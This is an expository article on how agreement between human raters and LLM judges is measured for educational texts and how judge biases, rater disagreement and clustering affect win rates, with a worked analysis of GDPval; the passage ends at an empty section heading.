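# Agreement between human raters and model judges on educational content, and what it means for win rates

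## How agreement between raters and win rates are measured

Language models now write explanations, replies to students' questions, feedback on mistakes and lesson plans. To evaluate these texts, researchers have people (raters) or prompted language models (judge models) compare them with texts by teachers or other experts (the expert baseline). Most studies report a win rate, which is the share of comparisons that the model-written text won, and a measure of how much the raters agreed. Different formulas for agreement can give very different values for the same votes.

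In a typical trial, a rater reads two replies to the same question, without knowing who wrote which, and picks the better one. This is a pairwise comparison, and it is a forced choice if the rules exclude ties. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) reproduces a 2023 exchange that could be used in such a trial. A student in an introductory Python course asked for help with a program that computed the distance between two points on the globe, because its output was always close but never correct. An educator replied that the lines converting degrees to radians had no effect because the program never stored the converted values, and included one corrected line of code. A language model might answer the same question in four paragraphs that name the error, explain that Python functions return values, and give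 the whole corrected program. A rater, perhaps another programming teacher, would then choose between the two replies.

An answer key can't determine which reply is better, because both find the bug. The educator's reply is short and leaves the student some work, while the model's explains more and gives the solution. The expert who wrote reference answers for Van Mullem and colleagues deliberately withheld complete solutions, but another course might want the full code. Automatic text comparison doesn't help much either, because scores such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference, and two good answers may share very few.

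### From scores to comparisons, and from people to models

The simplest method is to ask for a score, say from 1 to 5, but scores tend to cluster. *LLM-As-A-Judge* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that GPT-4o frequently rated tutoring conversations "Excellent". In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), two of ten judge models put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent points of the scale. Scores also depend on how strict the scorer is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered medical questions and then judged one another. The weakest model still received about 66% of the available points, even though it placed near the bottom of most rankings.

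Pairwise comparison removes the need for a rating scale, but comparing every pair of $n$ texts takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 per question for eight texts. A win also doesn't show how much better the chosen text was. A rater who picks the less bad of two poor explanations records the same vote as one who picks a brilliant explanation over a poor one.

People are slow and expensive raters, which is why judge models spread. The study that made them respectable was Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on writing, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Six chatbots of the time answered them, and 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, seeing each in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted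 as a tie. These are the agreement figures for the first part of each question:

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 66% | 85% |
| Two human raters | 63% | 81% |
| Random verdicts | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, which can happen when a judge sides with the majority. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three raters. The highest agreement any judge could reach is the rate at which the majority verdict (the consensus label) matches a randomly drawn rater, which was 90% with ties left out. GPT-4's 85% was about midway between the rate at which two raters agreed and that maximum.

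This result is limited in two ways. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better, so the headline figure depends on which chatbots took part. The study also didn't test judgments of teaching, and how well a judge model does on one kind of material is a poor guide to how well it does on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on several benchmarks. The chance-corrected agreement of one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 0.47 on MT-Bench to 0.28 on a set of harder items with objectively correct verdicts.

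### Agreement on verdicts

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{items with the same verdict}}{\text{all items}}$$

Two raters who toss coins will reach about 50% on a forced choice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that the raters' overall habits would produce by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k}$$

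Here $p_{1k}$ is the share of items to which rater 1 gives verdict $k$, and $p_{2k}$ is the same share for rater 2. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals the agreement expected by chance, and negative when it is less than that.

The correction can be drastic. Take 100 pairwise comparisons between a model's answer and a teacher's, with two raters who each prefer the model 95 times:

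| | Rater 2 picks the model | Rater 2 picks the teacher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the model | 90 | 5 | 95 |
| Rater 1 picks the teacher | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Suppose two raters each choose between a model and a teacher on 100 items. Both choose the model on 90 items and they disagree on the other ten, with each rater choosing the model on five of those. Raw agreement is 90%. But two raters who picked the model 95% of the time without reading anything would be expected to agree on $0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 90.5\%$ of items. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore $(0.90 - 0.905)/(1 - 0.905) \approx -0.05$. If the raters had instead agreed on the model for 45 items and on the teacher for 45, with the same ten disagreements, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

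The raters agree that the model usually wins, so the kappa of −0.05 does not prove that they are useless. But their votes show no sign that they can pick out the same exceptions, the cases where the teacher's answer was better. Reporting both measures is useful because kappa reveals this problem when raw agreement hides it, and especially because a lopsided win rate lowers kappa by itself.

Ties can also make raw agreement and kappa hard to compare. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement with people of 79% to 85% for their 21 judge models, but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but most of it probably arises because they exclude every item that the human rater called a tie from raw agreement and seem to keep those items when calculating kappa. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement $p_e$ would be about one third,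 and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of about 65%, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included.

Researchers often use verbal labels to describe kappa values. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites two scales. Landis and Koch call 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", while McHugh requires at least 0.80 for strong agreement. These labels are conventions, and the kappa between two experts on the same material is a more informative benchmark. *PRBench* (2025) grades answers to professional questions against criteria written by experts. The kappa between two experts was 0.589, and the kappas between three judge models and the experts ranged from 0.535 to 0.605. A judge's kappa of 0.60 would therefore be about as high as the kappa between experts,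 even though it is only "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and below McHugh's threshold.

For more than two raters per item there is Fleiss' kappa, which replaces raw agreement with the share of agreeing pairs of raters. If $n$ raters judge item $i$ and $n_{ik}$ of them give verdict $k$, then

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{n(n-1)}, \qquad \kappa_F = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}, \qquad \bar P_e = \sum_k p_k^2$$

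where $\bar P$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items and $p_k$ is the share of all votes that went to verdict $k$. Votes of A, A and B give $P_i = 1/3$. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle, as $1 - D_o/D_e$ (observed disagreement over the disagreement expected by luck), and copes with missing votes and numerical scales.

### Agreement on scores

When raters give scores, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, and Cohen's kappa treats the two alike. Weighted kappa does not:

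$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of items that rater 1 scores $i$ and rater 2 scores $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The weight $w_{ij}$ is $|i-j|$ in the linear version and $(i-j)^2$ in the quadratic version. The quadratic version penalizes large disagreements more heavily and often gives a higher value.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a different idea. Scores vary because the texts differ, because some raters are stricter than others, and because of noise. The ICC is the part of the variation that comes from the texts. For a single rater, and for the average of $k$ raters, it is

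$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}, \qquad \text{ICC}_k = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\text{ICC}_1}$$

The two can lie far apart. If $\text{ICC}_1$ is 0.30, the average of ten raters has an ICC of 0.81. A study may truthfully report "reliability of 0.81" when any one of its raters, taken alone, is mostly noise. Anyone who plans to rely on one teacher's opinion needs the single-rater figure. (Some software leaves $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ out of the denominator. The result is an ICC for "consistency", which forgives strictness.)

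Rank correlation drops the scores and keeps only the order. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d_i$ between the ranks that two raters give to item $i$. Kendall's compares the number of pairs of items that the raters put in the same order, $C$, with the number they put in opposite orders, $D$. Without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

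Both are 1 when the orders match, and that can happen without a single matching score. Suppose two raters score four explanations out of 5:

| Explanation | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 4 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 |

Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients are both exactly 1 because the two raters rank the explanations in the same order. Raw agreement is 0%, Cohen's kappa is −0.23, linear weighted kappa is 0.33 and the single-rater ICC is 0.77. All of these figures are correct, and which one matters depends on how the scores will be used. If the aim is to find the best explanation, rater 2's higher scores make no difference. If a school wants to publish everything that scores 4 or more, it would publish one explanation using rater 1's scores and two using rater 2's.

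With real judge models, agreement also looks stronger or weaker depending on the measure, though the differences are less extreme. Van Mullem and colleagues had a judge model and an expert score 100 answers to programming questions from 0 to 5. The scores were identical in 55% of cases and within one point in about 92%. Linear weighted kappa was 0.66, Spearman's coefficient 0.80 and Kendall's 0.71. All of these figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers had tuned the judge's prompt on the same 100 answers.

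### Win rates and the Bradley–Terry model

The usual formula for a win rate counts a tie as half a win:

$$W = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, the win rate is 60% if each tie counts as half a win, 62.5% if ties are left out, and 50% if ties count as losses.

A win rate also depends on whether it counts questions or votes. In *Can the current trends of AI handle a full course of mathematics?*, Alsayyad and Kadhem (2025) compared their own answers to 16 real student questions with GPT-4o's, as judged by about 30 respondents, mainly mathematics teachers and graduate students. The human answer won on 12 questions, or 75%, but it never drew more than 72.4% of the votes on any question. Counting each question by its consensus label records many narrow leads as full wins.

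A win rate also depends on the opponent. When several models and a teacher meet one another in different pairings, researchers often fit the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor $i$ a single strength $s_i$:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}, \qquad \beta_i = \ln s_i$$

The model is fitted by finding the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so one strength can be fixed at 1.

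Suppose model X beats a teacher in 20 of 30 comparisons, and model Y beats X in 20 of 30. Setting the teacher's strength to 1 gives X a strength of 2 and Y a strength of 4. The predicted rate at which Y would beat the teacher is then $4/(4+1) = 80\%$, although the two were never compared. X's average win rate is 50%, because it wins two thirds of its comparisons with the teacher and one third of those with Y. Removing Y from the study raises X's win rate to 67% but leaves its strength relative to the teacher at 2.

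The prediction depends on one number per competitor capturing everything raters care about. If raters prefer Y to X for its detail, X to the teacher for its tone, and the teacher to Y for pitching the answer at the right level, their preferences are circular and no set of strengths fits them. The order of presentation is easier to account for, by adding a constant to $\beta_i - \beta_j$ whenever competitor $i$ comes first. *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting judge models, traces this extension to work published in 1977.

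### Biases of judge models

Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position, first or second. Researchers detect it by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. They can then calculate the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose verdict changes, and the lean, which is how far the first-shown answer's share of wins is from one half. A judge that chooses at random between answers of similar quality has a high flip rate but no lean.

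Recent measurements of position bias vary widely. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found leans from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated a test unchanged, so repetition alone would have missed the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open-weight models and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed after a swap, more than independent random variation could produce. The same model's bias can also vary between datasets. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a set of text summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-dependent cases and chose whatever came second in 87% of them, but its lean on MT-Bench was only 0.041.

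*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports negligible position bias in five judge models, but it tested them on pairs of identical answers, which a judge can safely call a tie. Zheng and colleagues noted that the judge models of 2023 also called identical answers a tie, yet two of the three changed more than half their verdicts when the order of two similar answers was swapped.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, recording a win only when the two verdicts agree and a tie otherwise. This cancels any pure preference for a position, but as Awuni and colleagues point out, it also cancels any genuine preference on the pairs whose verdicts flipped. With many flips, the win rate moves towards 50%.

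Length bias is a preference for longer text regardless of content. The cleanest test pads an answer without adding information and checks whether the judge chooses it over the original. When Soumik did this, with padded versions nearly three times as long, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer version more often than the shorter by 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, while GPT-4o was neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter version by 12. Norman and colleagues correlated verdicts with the length difference between ordinary answers and found almost no correlation (below 0.011) for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The padding test is better evidence because ordinary answers differ in much besides length, and a correlation doesn't separate those differences. The same objection applies to the opposite finding by Ansari and colleagues, that a doubling of length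 was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in a ranking of eight, since the longer medical answers may have been more complete.

Formatting can matter more than length. When the content was the same, four of Soumik's five model judges strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time.

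Self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own text or that of similar models, is the hardest bias to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may be biased or may have written the best answers. Ansari and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. They measured bias as the average rank an answer got from the other seven judges minus the rank it got from the model that wrote it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average out of a possible seven, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by almost three. Win rates alone would have been a misleading measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of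 its rivals, but the other judges mostly ranked it first as well, so its measured bias was 0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of rivals and was still slightly biased. Revealing the names barely changed the average bias, which suggests that judges respond to something in the text.

Awuni and colleagues made the same kind of comparison between model families, with no judge scoring its own output, and found that judges favored models from their own family by 6.7 percentage points. More than half of this effect disappeared after they accounted for how predictable each text was to the judge, so familiarity with the text may explain much of the apparent family bias.

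Others doubt that judges favour their own text mainly because it is their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* reports that raw gaps ran in both directions among ten judges, and that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more than a comparable model's wrong answer. If it doesn't, the judge is just bad at hard questions. The disagreement is partly about definitions, but any systematic favour towards a model's text makes a win rate less fair, whatever its cause.

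Votes alone can't separate most judge biases from real differences in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that position bias is measurable because swapping two answers changes their positions but not the answers themselves. A swap doesn't change an answer's length or authorship, so it can't isolate their effects. If long answers keep winning, the judge may favor length or the long answers may be better, and the votes fit both explanations equally well. A statistical correction for length therefore has to assume how much of each is true. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as texts edited to vary in length but not content, independent human ratings, or a test of what students learned.

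## What rater disagreement does to a win rate

A win rate of 75% can come from raters who agree on every item or from raters who agree on fewer than two items in three. A school should act differently in these two cases. It can't tell them apart from the win rate alone, but it can if it also has a measure of agreement, because a short formula links the two numbers.

### How agreement and the win rate are related

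Suppose a study compares a model's text with a teacher's on $n$ items, with no ties. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the model's text on item $i$. The win rate is the average of these probabilities:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$$

Two independent raters agree on item $i$ if both pick the model, which has probability $p_i^2$, or both pick the teacher, which has probability $(1-p_i)^2$. The sum is $1 - 2p_i + 2p_i^2$. The average of $p_i^2$ over all items is $W^2 + \text{Var}(p_i)$, so the overall rate of agreement is

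$$A = 1 - 2W + 2\left(W^2 + \text{Var}(p_i)\right) = 1 - 2W(1-W) + 2\,\text{Var}(p_i)$$

The term $1 - 2W(1-W)$ is the agreement raters would reach by chance, given how often they pick the model overall. Any agreement above that comes from $\text{Var}(p_i)$, which measures how much support for the model varies from item to item. Fleiss' kappa then reduces to $\kappa = \text{Var}(p_i)/[W(1-W)]$.

Here are three sets of items that all give a win rate of 75%:

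| Set | Share of raters who prefer the model | Agreement | Kappa | Items won by a majority of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 75% on every item | 62.5% | 0 | 90% |
| Mixed | 100% on half the items, 50% on the other half | 75% | 0.33 | 75% |
| Unanimous | 100% on three quarters of the items, 0% on the rest | 100% | 1 | 75% |

A school might use these results to decide whether to replace its teachers' explanations with a tool's. In the disputed set, the tool's text is more popular on every topic, so the school's best option is to use the tool throughout, though a quarter of the staff will still prefer their colleague's version of any given explanation. In the unanimous set, everyone prefers the teacher's text on a quarter of the items. If those items have something in common, such as all dealing with fractions, the school can keep the teachers' explanations for them and use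 the tool for the rest, and every teacher will get the text they prefer every time. In the mixed set, the staff clearly prefer the tool's text on half the items and split evenly on the other half, where the school might as well choose on price.

The last column of the table shows what happens when a study counts majority verdicts. If each of five raters independently picks the model with probability 0.75, the model gets at least three votes with probability

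$$10(0.75)^3(0.25)^2 + 5(0.75)^4(0.25) + (0.75)^5 \approx 0.90$$

With nine raters the figure is 95%. A weaker preference of 60% becomes 68% with five raters and 85% with 25. So a majority win rate can rise just because the researchers hired more raters, without anyone liking the model's text more. It measures how often a committee would choose the model, which is reasonable to ask, but not how often a single teacher would. Alsayyad and Kadhem's mathematics study is an example of this gap.

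The $p_i$ in the formula does not record who disagrees. If support is 75% on every item, each teacher's choice may vary from one rating to the next, or three quarters of the teachers may always like the model's style while the others never like it. Agreement is 62.5% in both cases, but if tastes are stable, the school could let each teacher choose. Researchers can tell the cases apart by calculating a separate win rate for each rater or by asking the same raters again.

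The formula also assumes that both raters come from the same pool. If one rater picks the model 95% of the time and another 55%, the average win rate is 75%, but they would agree by chance on only 54.5% of items. A published agreement figure below $1 - 2W(1-W)$ is therefore a sign that the raters pick the model at different rates, unless the sample is small.

### What a judge model's errors do

When a judge model replaces the raters, its mistakes change the win rate itself. Two numbers describe them. The sensitivity $q_1$ is how often the judge picks the model in pairs that people give to the model. The specificity $q_0$ is how often it picks the human in pairs that people give to the human. If people's win rate is $W$, the judge will report

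$$W_J = W q_1 + (1-W)(1-q_0)$$

Researchers mostly use this equation for judges that mark answers right or wrong, but Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it also holds for win rates.

If a judge is right 80% of the time, whichever writer's text is better, and people prefer the model's text in 75% of pairs, the model's measured win rate will be $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 65\%$. Symmetric errors like these pull every win rate towards 50%. This makes strong models look weaker and weak ones look stronger, but their order stays the same as long as the judge is equally accurate on all of them.

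Errors that depend on authorship can move a win rate away from 50% even when people prefer the model and the human equally often. Suppose people are evenly split, and a judge picks the model in 90% of the pairs where people prefer the model and in 40% of the pairs where they prefer the human. The judge would agree with people in 75% of pairs, but by its choices the model's win rate would be $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 65\%$ instead of 50%.

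Both judges produce a win rate of 65%, and their agreement with people is similar, at 80% and 75%. Yet the true win rate is 75% in one case and 50% in the other. Readers therefore can't tell from an agreement figure even whether to adjust a judge's win rate up or down. They can work that out only if the study publishes $q_1$ and $q_0$ separately.

### Correcting the judge

Anyone who knows $q_1$ and $q_0$ can solve the equation for $W$:

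$$\hat W = \frac{W_J + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. It gives the correct win rate for both judges, with $(0.65 + 0.8 - 1)/0.6 = 75\%$ for the one with symmetric errors and $(0.65 + 0.6 - 1)/0.5 = 50\%$ for the one that favours the model.

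Researchers don't know $q_1$ and $q_0$ in advance, so they have to estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of pairs that both people and the judge have assessed. Errors in those estimates carry over into the result. In one example by Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-labelled items are enough for a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide. This example is favourable, though, because the corrected score is zero and the interval can't extend below zero.

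The result is much worse for the judge that favours the model. With a true win rate of 50%, 100 labelled pairs of each kind and unlimited judge verdicts, their variance formula gives an uncertainty of about 11 points in either direction for the corrected win rate. This is less precise than ignoring the judge and asking people about 200 pairs, which would give an uncertainty of about 7 points.

If a judge's errors are symmetric, the formula implies that it must match the human verdict at least 85% of the time to save any human labour, even in the most favourable case, a win rate of 50%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and none was accurate enough to beat a human-only evaluation. Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. The much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval,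 so whether a judge saves labour depends on how hard the pairs are to judge. On Chatbot Arena, the correction removed most of the bias from GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for six chatbots, but it left 95% intervals 18 to 27 points wide.

Disagreement among human raters is a deeper problem, because Lee and colleagues assume that raters agree or that researchers have already settled their disagreements. They leave other cases to future work. In the disputed set above, nothing about an item predicts which rater will dissent. Any judge, however good, will therefore pick the model equally often whether a rater preferred the model or the human. Then $q_1 = 1 - q_0$, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible. Majority voting doesn't fix this in the disputed set, because the rare majorities for the human also occur by chance. On other sets it can make the correction work, but the result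 is then a majority win rate.

Fiedler studies the case where the denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is small but not zero. Dividing by $J$ multiplies any error in the numerator by $1/J$. In a test with biology questions, the judge model Mistral Large had an estimated $J$ of 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. At 0.09, a one-point error in the raw score becomes an error of about 11 points after correction.

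The gap between 0.38 and 0.09 makes it risky to measure a judge's error rates on one model's texts and reuse them for every other model, even though reuse saves on expensive human labels. In the biology test, a comparison that reused its calibration gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Reuse looks especially risky for win rates because, with self-preference, a judge from the same company as one of two competing tools probably has different error rates on each.

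An alternative called PPI++ starts from the human votes and uses the judge only to refine them:

$$\hat W = \bar Y_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(W_{J,\text{test}} - W_{J,\text{cal}})$$

$\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the win rate from human raters on the calibration set. The bracket is the difference between the judge's win rates on the full test set and on the calibration set, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the human win rate. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed much better with poor judges than the Rogan–Gladen correction did. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this type become biased when the model's true win rate differs between the labelled items and the test items. They say their own method stays unbiased in that case, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

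Each side is right under its own assumptions, but PPI++ seems fairly clearly the better choice for a study of educational texts. If researchers have people label a random subset of the study's own pairs for each model, the labelled items don't differ systematically from the rest, so the objection to PPI++ no longer applies. Borrowing error rates from an older study, perhaps one on algebra when the new texts are about history, relies on the assumption that failed in the biology test.

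### Votes that share questions and raters

Suppose ten teachers each vote on the same 40 questions, and the model wins 75% of the 400 votes. Treating the votes as 400 independent observations gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/400} = 2.2$ points and a 95% interval from about 71% to 79%. This interval is usually too narrow. If the model wrote a terrible explanation for question 12, all ten teachers may vote against it, and those ten votes provide little more information than one vote would.

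With $m$ raters voting on each of $n$ questions, the standard error that allows for shared questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W(1-W)}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\kappa\bigr]}$$

where $\kappa$ is the same Fleiss' kappa as before. In the disputed set kappa is 0 and the simple interval is correct. In the mixed set kappa is one third, the standard error doubles, and the interval runs from 66.5% to 83.5%. In the unanimous set it runs from about 62% to 88%, because ten teachers who always agree supply no more information about the win rate than one teacher would. So high agreement, which makes the individual verdicts more trustworthy, also makes the votes worth less as a sample. Hiring more raters doesn't help in that case. The study needs more questions.

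The standard error in the unanimous set is 3.2 times the simple one. *evalci* (2026), a paper on statistical software, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for a similar difference in ordinary model evaluations, where standard errors that allow for clusters can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Repeated runs of a judge model on the same pair also form a cluster, so ten runs of one judge are not equivalent to ten raters.

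Shared raters matter as well. If two of the ten teachers dislike the model's style, they will vote against it on many of the 40 questions, and a different group of ten might have included five such teachers, or none. A researcher can deal with both problems as follows:

1. Calculate the model's win rate on each question, $w_i$, and from these the standard error due to questions, $\text{SE}_q = \sqrt{\sum_i (w_i - W)^2/[n(n-1)]}$.
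2. Do the same with each rater's own win rate to get $\text{SE}_r$.
3. Combine them as $\text{SE}^2 = \text{SE}_q^2 + \text{SE}_r^2 - \text{SE}_0^2$, where $\text{SE}_0$ is the simple standard error. Both of the other terms include the random noise in individual votes, and the subtraction prevents counting it twice.

In the mixed set, $\text{SE}_q$ is 4.3 points. If the ten teachers' own win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, $\text{SE}_r$ is 4.7 points. The combined standard error is then about 6 points, which gives an interval of roughly 63% to 87%, or slightly wider after allowing for having only ten raters. The model still beats the teacher's text, but the original interval of 71% to 79% was far too narrow.

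The bootstrap estimates the interval by simulation. The researcher repeatedly draws a new sample of questions from the study, with replacement, keeps all the votes on each question together, and recalculates the win rate. The middle 95% of these win rates form the interval. Resampling the raters as well accounts for uncertainty from the choice of raters. For corrected judge verdicts, Fiedler resamples the calibration items and the test items separately. When two models are tested on the same questions, their results on each question should stay together, because a hard question may affect both.

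Which units to resample depends on what the result is supposed to apply to. A school that will only use these 40 explanations doesn't need to resample the questions, though it may still need to resample its teachers. A company that advertises a win rate for its tool in general has to resample both questions and teachers.

### GDPval

The best-known win rate against professionals comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, accounting and journalism. None of the occupations is teaching, so GDPval is useful here for its method, not as evidence about educational content. The published results use 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, which took a professional almost seven hours each on average.

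In OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the expert baseline for each task was the task writer's own solution. Other professionals from the same occupation compared that solution with a model's, without labels, and rated the model's work as better, as good or worse. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders assessed each attempt, which made nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect, because some models had recognizable habits and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

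The original headline was that experts rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as better than or as good as the professional's. This measure counts every tie as a full success for the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports later results in three ways, and the last column here adds the usual win rate, with ties as half:

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | "No ties" | Ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
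| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

OpenAI announced the 70.9% figure as its first result at or above the level of human experts. The conclusion holds on the other measures too, since GPT-5.2 Thinking clearly won 49.8% of comparisons and clearly lost 29.1%. But 70.9% exaggerates the margin because it counts ties as wins. With 21.1% ties, two equally good competitors would each win or tie 60.6% of the time, so the right baseline is 60.6%, not 50%. Counted the same way, the professionals won or tied 50.2% of comparisons.

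The choice of measure also affects comparisons between sources. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows the GDPval leaderboard's win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gives only the combined share of wins and ties in its main comparison: 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Readers can't calculate an ordinary win rate from these figures without knowing the share of ties.

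In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They define agreement between two verdicts as 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half an agreement. By this measure, agreement between two experts averaged 70.8%. That average covers models of very different strength, and weak models raise it. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time.

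GPT-5 is a fairer test. Experts voting at random, in proportion to its shares of wins, ties and losses, would agree about 53% of the time. If experts agreed on its work at the average rate of 70.8%, their chance-corrected agreement would be about 0.37. They would get the same figure by all agreeing on 37% of GPT-5's work and voting at random, in those same proportions, on the rest.

A separate exercise points to a similar value. Other experts re-examined the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and in 23% of their ratings they judged the model's version better. The figure would have been about 35% if the second verdicts were unrelated to the first, and zero if they had always agreed. The second group probably knew the first verdict, since one of their options was to disagree with the original grader, so 23% may understate the disagreement.

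GDPval's win rates are still decent estimates of how often a professional would pick the model's work. A single verdict on a single piece of work is much less informative, because a second expert would often reach the opposite verdict.

OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as within 5% of the agreement between people. Chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement if both sides have similar voting habits. The grader is 15.7 points above 50% and the experts are 20.8 points above it, so the grader achieves at most about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, and less if the chance level is higher. The grader also agreed less with people on the work of strong OpenAI models, which the paper connects to self-preference. A single average agreement figure is not enough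 to correct an error that depends on who produced the work. OpenAI calls the grader "not yet as reliable as expert graders" and doesn't use it to replace them.

The paper's confidence intervals for agreement come from a bootstrap that resamples the grades for each piece of work but keeps the work fixed. They measure how much the figures might change with other verdicts on the same work, but not with other tasks. For a win rate near 50%, treating the 1,980 comparisons as independent would give a margin of about 2 points. With a kappa of 0.37, the margin is between 3 and 4.5 points, depending on how similar a model's three attempts at a task are. That is still precise enough to show that GPT-5.2 Thinking did much better than GPT-5. But the paper also reports win rates by occupation, each based on only five tasks. By the same calculation, a 50% win rate for a single occupation has a margin of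 roughly 20 to 30 points.

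## Law professors choosing between colleagues' answers and model answers

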